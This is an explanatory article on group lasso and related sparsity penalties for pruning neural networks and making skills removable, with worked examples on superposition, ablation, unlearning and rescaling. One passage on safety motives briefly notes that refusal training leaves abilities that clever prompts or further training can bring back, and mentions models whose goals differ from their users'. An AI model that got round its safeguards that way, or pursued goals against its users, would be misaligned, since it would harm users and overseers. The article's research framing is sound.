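# Structured sparsity penalties for modular training and removable skills in neural networks

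## Neurons, skills, pruning and unlearning

A structured sparsity penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training loss that pushes whole groups of weights to zero together, for example all the weights of one neuron. Engineers first used such penalties to shrink image-recognition networks, because a neuron whose weights are all zero contributes nothing and can be deleted. Researchers now ask whether the same penalty can also make a network learn each skill in its own set of neurons. If so, deleting a skill's neurons would remove that skill, and deleting all the others would leave only that skill.

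The idea rests on assumptions about how networks work internally, and some of these are hard to reconcile with what researchers have found.

### What there is to delete

A neuron takes numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before it, multiplies each by an incoming weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In this literature that function is often the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

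$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation, which reaches each neuron in the next layer through an outgoing weight. For example, a neuron with incoming weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 has an activation of 4 when its inputs are 3 and 1. When the inputs are 1 and 3, the total is −2, so the activation is zero and the neuron has no effect on later layers.

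*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) treats a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights as one group, which is penalized and pruned as a unit. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) deletes a neuron by setting these same parameters to zero. Zeroing the incoming weights and bias is enough to silence a ReLU neuron, because it then always outputs zero. If the outgoing weights are zero too, the neuron can be removed from the weight matrices entirely.

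Convolutional networks have larger parts. They slide small patterns of weights, called filters, across an image, and each filter produces a channel, a map of where its pattern appears. The link between two channels is a small grid of weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron in *Zoom In*. In that network, a 5×5 grid connects an early curve detector to a later one.

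A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it, first through attention heads, which move information between positions, and then through a block of neurons called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, in which the MLP adds $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2$ to the residual vector $h$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function.

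| Part | What it computes or carries | Weights that go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron in a fully connected layer | One activation | Its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights |
| Convolutional filter | One channel | The filter, and the next layer's weights that read its channel |
| MLP neuron in a transformer | One activation at each text position | One row of $W_1$, one entry of $b_1$, one column of $W_2$ |
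| Attention head | A transfer of information between positions | Its query, key, value and output matrices |
| Residual-stream dimension | One number of the shared vector at each position | Every weight in the network that reads from it or writes to it |

Deleting an MLP neuron directly changes one layer, while deleting a residual-stream dimension directly changes every layer. Choosing the groups for a sparsity penalty therefore means guessing the scale at which skills can be separated.

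### Training with a penalty

The training loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the right ones on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step, the training program computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ is the step size.

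A penalty changes what the program minimises, from $L(\theta)$ to

$$L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta).$$

$R$ depends only on the weights. For the group lasso, the main penalty in this subject, it is the sum over groups of the Euclidean length of each group's weight vector. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts relative to the loss. When $\lambda$ is zero, training is ordinary. As $\lambda$ grows, a group has to lower the loss by more to stay above zero, and a large enough $\lambda$ drives every group to zero.

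The location of the zeros in a network's weights matters as much as their number. A penalty on single weights produces unstructured sparsity, in which zeros are scattered through the matrices and most neurons may keep working with fewer connections. Structured sparsity sets whole groups of weights to zero, so entire parts of the network can be removed.

### Skills, ablation and pruning

A skill, which many papers call a capability, is the ability to do well on a specified distribution of inputs. A network can fit its training examples and still do badly on new ones, so fitting them doesn't show that it has the skill. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines training as reducing error on a finite dataset, and learning as reducing expected error on the distribution that the dataset was drawn from.

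In practice a dataset has to stand in for the distribution, so a skill is only as well defined as its dataset. When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to separate coding from general text, about a tenth of their general dataset, the Pile, was itself code. They had to filter out most of that code to make the comparison meaningful.

To find out which parts a skill uses, researchers turn to ablation: they set a part to zero and see what changes. Michaud and colleagues make this into a score. For a group $g$ and a skill with distribution $D$,

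$$s_g = \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl(L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta_g^{*}),y)\bigr)\Bigr|,$$

where $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output on input $x$, $y$ is the right answer, and $\theta_g^{*}$ is the set of weights with group $g$ at zero. A high score means that the loss on the skill moves a lot without the group.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Pochinkov and Schoots point out that when one part of a network is removed, a backup part often takes over its job, so an important part can score near zero. Scores can also be too high, because zero may be a value the next layer rarely receives, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore relies mainly on counterfactual ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with the one it has on a contrasting input. Another alternative,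 mean ablation, substitutes the neuron's average activation. Here, "ablation" without a qualifier means setting to zero.

Pruning permanently removes parts of a network. It usually reduces performance even on the skill being kept, and recovery training, a further round of training on that skill, restores some of the lost performance. If a short round restores the skill, most of the machinery behind it survived pruning, whereas a long round might have taught the skill again. Narrowing combines these tools to turn a general network into one that keeps a chosen skill and loses others.

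### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained network to remove chosen knowledge or a chosen skill, whereas narrowing starts from what to keep. Unlearning uses a forget set of examples of what to remove and a retain set of examples of what to keep.

"Unlearning" has two meanings, which Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate with a network that has learned to classify shapes and a forget set of one star and two circles. One aim is to undo the effect of those three examples, as privacy law might require for someone's personal data. After a perfect result, the network still recognises circles, because plenty of other circles remain in the training data. The other aim is to remove the ability to recognise circles and stars at all, so the removal has to generalise from the three examples to every circle and star. They call the first task "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a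 whole behaviour, which includes skill removal.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) study this kind of removal in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Their retain and forget sets contain examples of wanted and unwanted abilities. These examples need not come from the training data, so the experimenter chooses the boundary between the two sets. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect defines what the network should forget. If the forget set is Python code and the retain set is English prose, the data don't determine whether the network should still be able to write Java.

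A network may fail every question about a skill while its weights still contain much of what the skill needs. This is called suppression, and testing only the outputs can miss it. The relearning test checks for suppression by training the edited network on a little forget-set data and measuring how fast the skill returns. Lee and colleagues compare the edited network with an "oracle", a model trained from scratch on the same data with everything about the skill filtered out. If the edited network relearns the skill much faster than the oracle learns it, some of the skill was still in the weights.

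### Why a skill need not have neurons of its own

All of this is complicated by the fact that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated inputs. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They checked whether it was detecting something that cats and cars share and concluded that it was not, because the images that activate it most contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. The same network has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer the car signal spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

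A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a wheel". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one neuron holds two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either present (1) or absent (0). The neuron's incoming weights are 1 and −1, so its value is $h = f_1 - f_2$. It has no ReLU, so $h$ can be negative. The next layer reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

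| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $h$ | First feature as read | Second feature as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, that row occurs with probability $p^2$ and produces two errors, so the expected error is $2p^2$. If the neuron instead represents only one feature and the other is always read as absent, the expected error is $p$. At $p = 0.05$, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Sharing has the lower expected error as long as $p$ is below one half.

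Deleting the neuron removes both features, and no choice of neurons to delete removes one and keeps the other. Zeroing only the weight from $f_1$, however, leaves $h = -f_2$, and the network then recovers the second feature correctly every time. The two features can therefore be separated by removing individual weights, but not by removing whole neurons, which is the level at which a group penalty works.

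Trained networks do find such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in opposite pairs like the pair above. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions is useful when features seldom occur together, which is true of many pairs of unrelated skills, such as knowledge of Python and of Roman history, which few documents require together.

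Superposition is well established in toy models, but in large language models it is still "a hypothesis, not an established fact", as Barez and colleagues put it. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues give an example with two features and two neurons. If each neuron represents one feature, rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, though no information is lost and the features do not interfere. The cause of polysemanticity matters for separating skills. When features are merely rotated, there are enough neurons to give each feature its own, so a clean arrangement exists for training to find. But separating features that are packed into too few neurons requires adding neurons or giving something up.

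Skills can also overlap because they need the same intermediate steps. For example, addition and multiplication both begin with reading digits. Whatever the reason, skills that depend on the same neurons or weights are entangled, and deleting one damages the other.

Ordinary training does produce some specialisation, but deleting a skill cleanly requires a high degree of it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that, in the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ablating the neurons tied to a domain hurts performance in that domain more than ablating neurons tied to other domains. This held in all four domains tested and for zero, mean and counterfactual ablation.

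### Why anyone wants removable skills

The most practical reason to remove skills from a network is to make it smaller. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best models at mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. A coding assistant built on such a model includes all of this knowledge, and a network with only the coding parts would be cheaper to run.

Safety is another reason to remove skills from a model. Pochinkov and Schoots see removing high-risk skills as a precaution against people who would misuse a model and against models whose goals differ from their users'. Michaud and colleagues mention abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The usual alternative is to train a model to refuse, but Lee and colleagues note that this leaves the underlying ability in place, and a clever prompt or a little further training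 can bring it out.

Narrow networks may also be easier to understand and check. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Showing that the parts responsible for an ability have been removed would be better evidence of its absence, provided those parts were correctly identified.

### The argument in four premises

The case for using a structured sparsity penalty to make skills removable comes down to four claims.

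1. The penalty empties groups: many end at zero, or so close that deleting them costs little, while the network still performs well.
2. The groups that remain line up with skills.
3. Deleting a skill's groups spares the other skills.
4. The deleted skill does not come back cheaply.

The penalty could empty some groups and still leave every surviving neuron thoroughly polysemantic. The claim that the surviving groups align with skills is much stronger, because the penalty contains no term for skills. It penalises every group in use, whatever the group does, so it could just as well favour packing several skills into a few neurons. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, propose that sparsity penalties organise a network that learns several tasks into task-selective modules, without anyone drawing the boundaries beforehand.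 Their penalty acts on single weights, so applying their claim to whole neurons requires a further inference. Experimenters can also steer the outcome by applying the penalty while training only on the skill they want to keep.

Even with alignment, deleting one skill can damage others, because a group that is essential to coding can also contribute to the network's French. And even if a deletion appears successful on both the retain and forget sets, the network may keep enough of the skill for a few steps of training to restore it.

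How many of the four claims must hold depends on the purpose. If the goal is a small coding model, it doesn't matter whether the network could quickly relearn Roman history. Removing weapons knowledge before publishing a model's weights requires all four, since anyone who downloads the weights can train them further.

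## How the group lasso sets whole groups of weights to zero

Most penalties shrink weights without making any of them exactly zero. The first of the four claims requires a penalty that sets whole groups of weights to zero, and whether a penalty can do this depends on its formula. Penalising the sum of the groups' Euclidean norms can set some groups to zero, while penalising the sum of the squared norms generally only shrinks them.

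### The four penalties

Split the weights into groups that do not overlap. Let $w_g$ be the vector of weights in group $g$, $p_g$ the number of weights in it, and $\lVert w_g\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} w_i^2}$ its Euclidean length. Four penalties matter here:

| Penalty | $R(\theta)$ | What it can set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | $\sum_i w_i^2$ | Usually nothing |
| L1, or lasso | $\sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ | Single weights |
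| Group lasso | $\sum_g \sqrt{p_g}\,\lVert w_g\rVert$ | Whole groups |
| Sparse group lasso | $(1-\alpha)\sum_g \sqrt{p_g}\,\lVert w_g\rVert + \alpha\sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ | Whole groups, and single weights in the groups that remain |

Squared L2 is the usual penalty in deep learning, called weight decay because it shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. If every group contains one weight, the group lasso is the same as L1. The sparse group lasso mixes the two, from pure group lasso at $\alpha = 0$ to pure L1 at $\alpha = 1$.

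The group lasso comes from statistics. In linear regression, the lasso drops unhelpful variables by setting their coefficients to zero, but some variables only make sense as a set. For example, a statistician who uses a person's region as a predictor has to code it as several yes/no variables, but wants to know whether region as a whole matters. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed the group lasso for such cases and credited the formula to Bakin, who had proposed it in 1999.

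The factor $\sqrt{p_g}$ corrects for group size. Suppose each weight in a group has a gradient of typical size $\sigma$ from noise alone. The gradient for the whole group then has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{p_g}$, so a group of 400 weights gets twice as large a gradient from noise as a group of 100. Without the factor, large groups would stay nonzero more easily just because of their size. Yuan and Lin chose it because it makes the results resemble those of a standard analysis of variance. When all groups are the same size, the factor is a constant that $\lambda$ can absorb, which is why many definitions omit it.

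The group lasso does not encourage individual weights to be zero inside a group that survives. *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) added the L1 term to get zeros within groups as well as whole groups of zeros, and *A Sparse-Group Lasso* (Simon, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) developed the method. Apart from the size factor, the form in the table, with a single $\alpha$, follows the presentation of that method in *sparsegl* (Liang, Cohen and colleagues, 2024).

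Two papers from 2016 applied these penalties to neurons in deep networks but grouped the weights differently. *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues, 2016) put each neuron's outgoing weights in one group. *Learning the Number of Neurons in Deep Networks* (Alvarez and Salzmann, 2016) grouped each neuron's incoming weights with its bias. It also set $\lambda$ separately for different layers, with a lower value for the first few so that training would not remove too many neurons there. The choice between incoming and outgoing weights matters because they can compensate for each other, as shown below.

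### Why the unsquared length gives exact zeros

Each penalty adds a pull towards zero to the gradient of the loss. For one group, leaving out the size factor, the pulls are

$$\nabla\,\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 = 2\lambda w, \qquad \nabla\,\lambda\lVert w\rVert = \lambda\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

For a group with weight vector $w$, the gradient of the squared L2 penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ has length $2\lambda\lVert w\rVert$, so it shrinks with the group. The gradient of the group lasso penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$ is $\lambda w/\lVert w\rVert$, which has length $\lambda$ for any nonzero $w$. When a group shrinks from length 1 to length 0.001, the squared L2 gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, while the group lasso gradient stays the same length.

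Suppose the gradient of the loss has length $G > 0$ when the group is at zero, so that moving the group away from zero in some direction would reduce the loss. Under squared L2, the penalty's pull shrinks toward zero as the group does, so even a tiny $G$ is enough to keep the group at a small nonzero length. Under the group lasso, the group stays at zero whenever $G \le \lambda$, or $G \le \lambda\sqrt{p_g}$ with the size factor. Yuan and Lin derive this as the exact condition for a group to be zero in linear regression. The group can stay at zero for a range of loss gradients because the length function has a sharp point there, like the tip of a cone, and so has no single slope.

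The same balance of pulls gives a meaning to the lengths of the surviving groups. When training has settled, the loss gradient on a surviving group must cancel the penalty's pull, so $\nabla L = -\lambda w/\lVert w\rVert$. To first order, deleting the group changes the loss by

$$-w\cdot\nabla L = \lambda\lVert w\rVert.$$

*Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal* (Duersch, Es-Sebbani and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the group's utility. Ablating a longer group should therefore increase the loss more, and we can estimate this without running the ablation. However, the estimate is only first-order, and it holds at a point that training only approaches. It also concerns the loss on all the training data, so a group that matters greatly for one rare skill can still be short.

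### The proximal update

The sharp point at zero is awkward for ordinary gradient descent, so optimisers designed for such penalties split each step in two. They first take a gradient step on the loss alone, which brings the group to some vector $v$. They then apply the proximal update, which finds the best compromise between staying near $v$ and having a low penalty:

$$w^{\text{new}} = \arg\min_w\; \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert w - v\rVert^2 + \lambda\sqrt{p_g}\,\lVert w\rVert.$$

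This has a simple solution. Of all the vectors with a given length $r$, the closest to $v$ is the one that points in the same direction, at a distance of $\lvert r - \lVert v\rVert\rvert$. Only the length is then left to choose, by minimising

$$\frac{(r - \lVert v\rVert)^2}{2\eta} + \lambda\sqrt{p_g}\,r \qquad \text{over } r \ge 0.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $r = \lVert v\rVert - \eta\lambda\sqrt{p_g}$. If that is negative, the best available length is zero. With the threshold $\tau = \eta\lambda\sqrt{p_g}$, the update is

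$$w^{\text{new}} = \max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \frac{\tau}{\lVert v\rVert}\Bigr)\,v.$$

This operation is called block soft-thresholding. It shortens the vector by $\tau$ without changing its direction, and replaces any vector shorter than $\tau$ with zero. The L1 version does the same to each weight separately. Without the size factor, the sparse group lasso update applies the L1 version with threshold $\alpha\tau$ and then the group version with threshold $(1-\alpha)\tau$.

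With a threshold of 0.2, the vector $(0.05, 0.6)$ has length 0.602, so the group lasso multiplies it by $1 - 0.2/0.602 = 0.668$. The vector $(0.12, 0.09)$ has length 0.15, which is below the threshold, so the group lasso sets both weights to zero. The table compares the four penalties, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for the sparse group lasso. The squared L2 update divides every weight by $1 + 2\tau = 1.4$.

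| Penalty | $(0.05,\ 0.6)$ becomes | $(0.12,\ 0.09)$ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | $(0.036,\ 0.429)$ | $(0.086,\ 0.064)$ |
| L1 | $(0,\ 0.4)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |
| Group lasso | $(0.033,\ 0.401)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |
| Sparse group lasso | $(0,\ 0.4)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |

L1 sets the weight of 0.05 to zero because that weight is small, while the group lasso keeps it because the other weight in its group is large. In the second column, L1 also sets the whole group to zero, but only because both weights happen to be below 0.2. In a neuron with hundreds of weights, a few would usually be above that threshold, so the neuron would stay in the network with most of its connections missing.

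### Few groups, with weight spread inside them

The group lasso therefore produces sparsity between groups but not within them. Again leaving out the size factor, the penalty on four weights of 0.5 is 1 if they are all in one group and 2 if each is in its own group. The penalty on the same weights is smaller when they are in fewer groups.

Within a group, however, the penalty favors many small weights over a few large ones. A neuron that reads one input with a weight of 1 has an incoming weight vector of length 1. If it reads 100 inputs with a weight of 0.01 each, the absolute values still add up to 1, but the length is only 0.1. When the 100 inputs carry nearly the same signal, the two neurons compute nearly the same thing, but the one with many small connections has a tenth of the penalty.

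*MOSAIC* (Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues, 2026) considers a group lasso but rejects it because of this property. Its model looks for hidden factors behind scientific time series, and each factor should influence only a few of the measured variables. The groups would be columns, each holding one factor's influences on all the variables. A column with its whole influence $\beta$ on one of $n$ variables has a penalty of $\beta$, while a column with the same total spread evenly has a penalty of only $\beta/\sqrt{n}$. The penalty is therefore lower for the diffuse pattern that the model is meant to avoid. *MOSAIC* instead uses an entropy penalty, which depends only on how each column's influence is distributed and is lowest when all of it falls on one variable.

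One experiment compared an entropy penalty with the group lasso on synthetic data with six true factors, using five random seeds. On a score for recovering the right variables, entropy reached 0.978 and the group lasso 0.911 at the best of four penalty strengths. At the highest strength, the group lasso's score fell to 0.556 because it had shrunk whole columns until noise determined which entries were largest.

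The gap between 0.978 and 0.911 is smaller than the group lasso's variation between seeds, so the comparison at its best setting is weak evidence. A version with no sparsity penalty scored only 0.378, so the group lasso helped considerably even though it favors diffuse columns. The argument about penalty size also assumes that the concentrated and diffuse columns fit the data equally well, and often they don't. Still, the penalty alone does not push surviving neurons toward narrow functions.

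### How rescaling defeats a one-sided penalty

For a ReLU neuron, let $a$ be the vector of incoming weights, together with the bias if the penalty covers it, and let $b$ be the vector of outgoing weights. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive number $c$, multiplying $a$ and the bias by $c$ and dividing $b$ by $c$ does not change the network's function.

The neuron from the first section has an activation of 4 on the inputs 3 and 1. If its outgoing weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the next layer. With $c = 0.01$, the activation is 0.04 and the outgoing weight is 50, so the contribution is still 2. A group lasso penalty on $a$ alone falls by a factor of 100, although the neuron is as important as before.

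Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, consider a deep linear network with an L1 penalty on every second layer. Rescaling the weights can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without setting any weight to zero, so the training problem has no proper solution. They add that gradient descent finds such rescalings slowly. In practice, the weights may therefore move only partway toward them, and their final sizes depend on how long training ran.

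Alvarez and Salzmann penalise the incoming weights of every layer, which leaves less room for this loophole because one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights and are penalised there. Michaud and colleagues close the loophole directly by putting each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in the same group.

Normalisation layers also let the penalty make a filter's weights tiny without changing the network's outputs. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset. If training halves all the weights of a filter before such a layer, the normalisation undoes the change. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the weights keep their relative values, so shrinking them doesn't help identify which ones to prune. Ye and colleagues penalise $\gamma$ instead, since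 it multiplies a signal of standard size. When $\gamma$ is zero, the channel's output is constant, and the next layer's bias can absorb it.

Transformers have similar problems. Duersch and colleagues point out that an attention head can scale up its value matrix and scale down its output matrix without changing what it computes. Many language models also use RMS normalisation, which divides the vector at each position by the root mean square of its entries. Removing one dimension of the residual stream changes this divisor and rescales all the other dimensions, so Duersch and colleagues had to modify the normalisation to let dimensions disappear smoothly.

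### What a penalty costs after the best rescaling

If rescaling is free, a penalty's real cost for a neuron is the lowest value that any rescaling can give it. For squared L2 on both sides, this means minimising over $c$:

$$\lVert ca\rVert^2 + \lVert b/c\rVert^2 = c^2\lVert a\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{c^2} \;\ge\; 2\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert.$$

The inequality holds because $x + y \ge 2\sqrt{xy}$ for any two non-negative numbers, with equality when they are the same. Here that happens at $c = \sqrt{\lVert b\rVert/\lVert a\rVert}$, which makes the two sides equally long. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) states the result as the neural balance theorem: in any network that minimises the loss with weight decay, every ReLU neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of equal length. With the customary factor of ½ in front of weight decay, the penalty on a network with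 one hidden layer becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{neurons}}\bigl(\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2\bigr) \;\longrightarrow\; \lambda\sum_{\text{neurons}}\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert.$$

The right-hand side is equivalent to a group lasso. If we divide each neuron's incoming weights $a$ by their length and multiply its outgoing weights $b$ by the same length, the outgoing weights become $u = \lVert a\rVert\,b$. The penalty is then $\lambda\sum\lVert u\rVert$, and because the lengths are not squared, it can set whole neurons to zero. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) calls this the "secret sparsity of weight decay".

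The earlier argument that squared L2 leaves groups at small nonzero lengths doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the loss gradient keeps its size as the group shrinks. In a neuron, the loss gradient on $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient on $b$ is proportional to the activation, which shrinks with $a$. When $a$ and $b$ are both small, the loss and penalty gradients are small too, and if the penalty gradient is larger, it stays larger all the way to zero.

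In deeper fully connected networks the formula is more complicated, because each inner weight is outgoing for one neuron and incoming for another. *PathProx* (2022) counts the inner layers' weights twice to account for this, and still finds that weight decay penalises an average of the products $\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert$. Ordinary weight decay therefore already pushes networks somewhat towards setting all of a neuron's weights to zero, so an experiment that compares it with a group lasso is comparing two sparsity penalties.

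Now put both sides of the neuron into one group and penalise its length. The same rescaling gives

$$\sqrt{c^2\lVert a\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{c^2}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{2\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert},$$

so the group lasso becomes $\lambda\sum\sqrt{2\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert}$. The product $q = \lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert$ measures how strongly the neuron can affect the next layer. Weight decay charges in proportion to $q$, and the group lasso charges in proportion to its square root.

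The square root matters when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose a network can do a job with either one neuron of $q = 1$ or two identical neurons of $q = 0.5$. The weight decay penalty is $\lambda$ for both arrangements. The group lasso penalty is $1.41\lambda$ for the single neuron and $2\lambda$ for the pair, so merging the pair lowers the penalty.

It can also eliminate small neurons that would be worth keeping if they grew. Suppose a neuron lowers the loss by exactly $q$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. At $q = 0.04$, the neuron lowers the loss by 0.04 and adds a penalty of $0.1\sqrt{0.08} = 0.028$, so keeping it lowers the total. At $q = 0.01$, it lowers the loss by 0.01 but adds a penalty of 0.014, so shrinking it to zero lowers the total, even though growing it would eventually lower the total more. Once its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, their loss gradients are zero too, and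 the neuron cannot return. Which neurons survive therefore depends partly on how large they were when the penalty began to act.

Duersch and colleagues prove that penalising the product $\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert$ directly is unstable, even though rescaling does not affect the product. The penalty's gradient has length $\lambda\lVert b\rVert$ with respect to $a$ and $\lambda\lVert a\rVert$ with respect to $b$, so the shorter side shrinks faster and the imbalance grows. Eventually one side is nearly zero, the other has grown to compensate, and the network becomes too sensitive to each update. Their method, GaugeLasso, instead uses a separate group lasso for each side. The lowest value of $\lambda_a\lVert a\rVert + \lambda_b\lVert b\rVert$ over all rescalings is $2\sqrt{\lambda_a\lambda_b\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert}$, which again grows with the square root of the product, but the balance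 between the two sides is stable.

They tested it by training eight-layer transformers to do polynomial long division. Of 25 runs, 18 converged, and the penalty reduced the computation needed per token by a factor of 148 to 255 with perfect accuracy. When they pruned fully trained models using the same measure of utility, they could not compress them at all. This is strong evidence that applying the penalty during training can make a network reorganise into fewer parts, rather than just reveal which parts were idle. However, each network had only one task, so the result supports the claim about emptying groups but does not show whether the remaining groups correspond to skills.

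### Why gradient descent stops short of zero

The penalty makes exact zeros optimal, but gradient descent has trouble reaching them because the penalty's pull stays equally strong as the weights approach zero. If the step size times the penalty strength is 0.05, a single weight at 0.03 with no effect on the loss moves to −0.02 on the next step, then back to 0.03, and keeps alternating between the two. A group with no effect on the loss oscillates the same way, along the line through its current position and zero. In stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the loss gradient from a small random batch of examples, noise in the estimates also moves the group. A smaller step size narrows the oscillation but doesn't end it.

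The simplest remedy is thresholding, which means training with the penalty and then setting every group below some length to zero. Scardapane and colleagues do this, and report that standard optimisers otherwise work well with the penalty. But the threshold is hard to choose. Ye and colleagues object that thresholding is not guaranteed to preserve the network's function, and that the right threshold can differ from layer to layer. Rescaling makes the choice harder, because the length of a neuron's incoming or outgoing weights alone may be a poor guide to its importance. Thresholding the product of the two lengths is safer.

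Proximal steps produce exact zeros during training. Alvarez and Salzmann take ordinary gradient steps on the loss and apply block soft-thresholding at the end of each epoch (once every 12,000 batches in their ImageNet experiments). Ye and colleagues apply the L1 version to the scales $\gamma$ after every step. Proximal steps are the mathematically direct solution, but they require changing the optimiser. The closed formula also assumes one step size for the whole group, whereas optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight.

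Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, leave the optimiser alone and change how the network stores its weights. They write each group's weight vector as a vector $\omega$ multiplied by $D - 1$ trainable numbers, called gates:

$$w = \omega\,\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{D-1}.$$

They then apply ordinary weight decay to the factors, with the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{D}\bigl(\lVert\omega\rVert^2 + \gamma_1^2 + \dots + \gamma_{D-1}^2\bigr)$. With $D = 2$ there is one gate, and

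$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\bigl(\lVert\omega\rVert^2 + \gamma^2\bigr) \;\ge\; \lambda\,\lvert\gamma\rvert\,\lVert\omega\rVert = \lambda\lVert w\rVert,$$

with equality when the two factors are the same size. This is the derivation for weight decay on a neuron over again, except that Kolb and colleagues create the rescaling freedom on purpose. For general $D$ the lowest penalty is $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^{2/D}$. Two factors give the group lasso, without the size factor, and four give the square root of the length, which pushes small groups towards zero harder.

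The gated penalty is smooth everywhere, so gradient descent doesn't overshoot. As a group shrinks, the penalty's gradient on each factor shrinks, but so does the loss gradient, because the loss gradient on $\omega$ is multiplied by the gate and the loss gradient on the gate is multiplied by $\omega$. A group that the penalty is pushing towards zero keeps shrinking by a fixed proportion at each step until it is too small to measure. After training, the factors are multiplied together and the empty groups are removed.

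Kolb and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the gated problem gives a local minimum of the original one, and vice versa. They also prove that, for infinitely small steps, the difference between the squared sizes of any two factors of a group shrinks in proportion to $e^{-4\lambda t/D}$, where $t$ is training time. Training therefore starts out smooth and approaches the exact penalty exponentially, and faster when $\lambda$ is larger. These results do not guarantee that training finds a good minimum, and the effect of large step sizes remains an open question.

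Their experiments agree with the theory. On simulated linear regression with 40 groups of variables, seven of them informative, two-factor gating matched the solution of a proximal optimiser once $\lambda$ was large enough, while plain gradient descent on the group lasso ended far from it. On image classifiers, where each group was a filter, gating was more accurate at a given sparsity than a group lasso followed by pruning. For the VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 images, the reported theoretical speed-ups are 11 to 53 times for gating and about 7 times for the group lasso with pruning.

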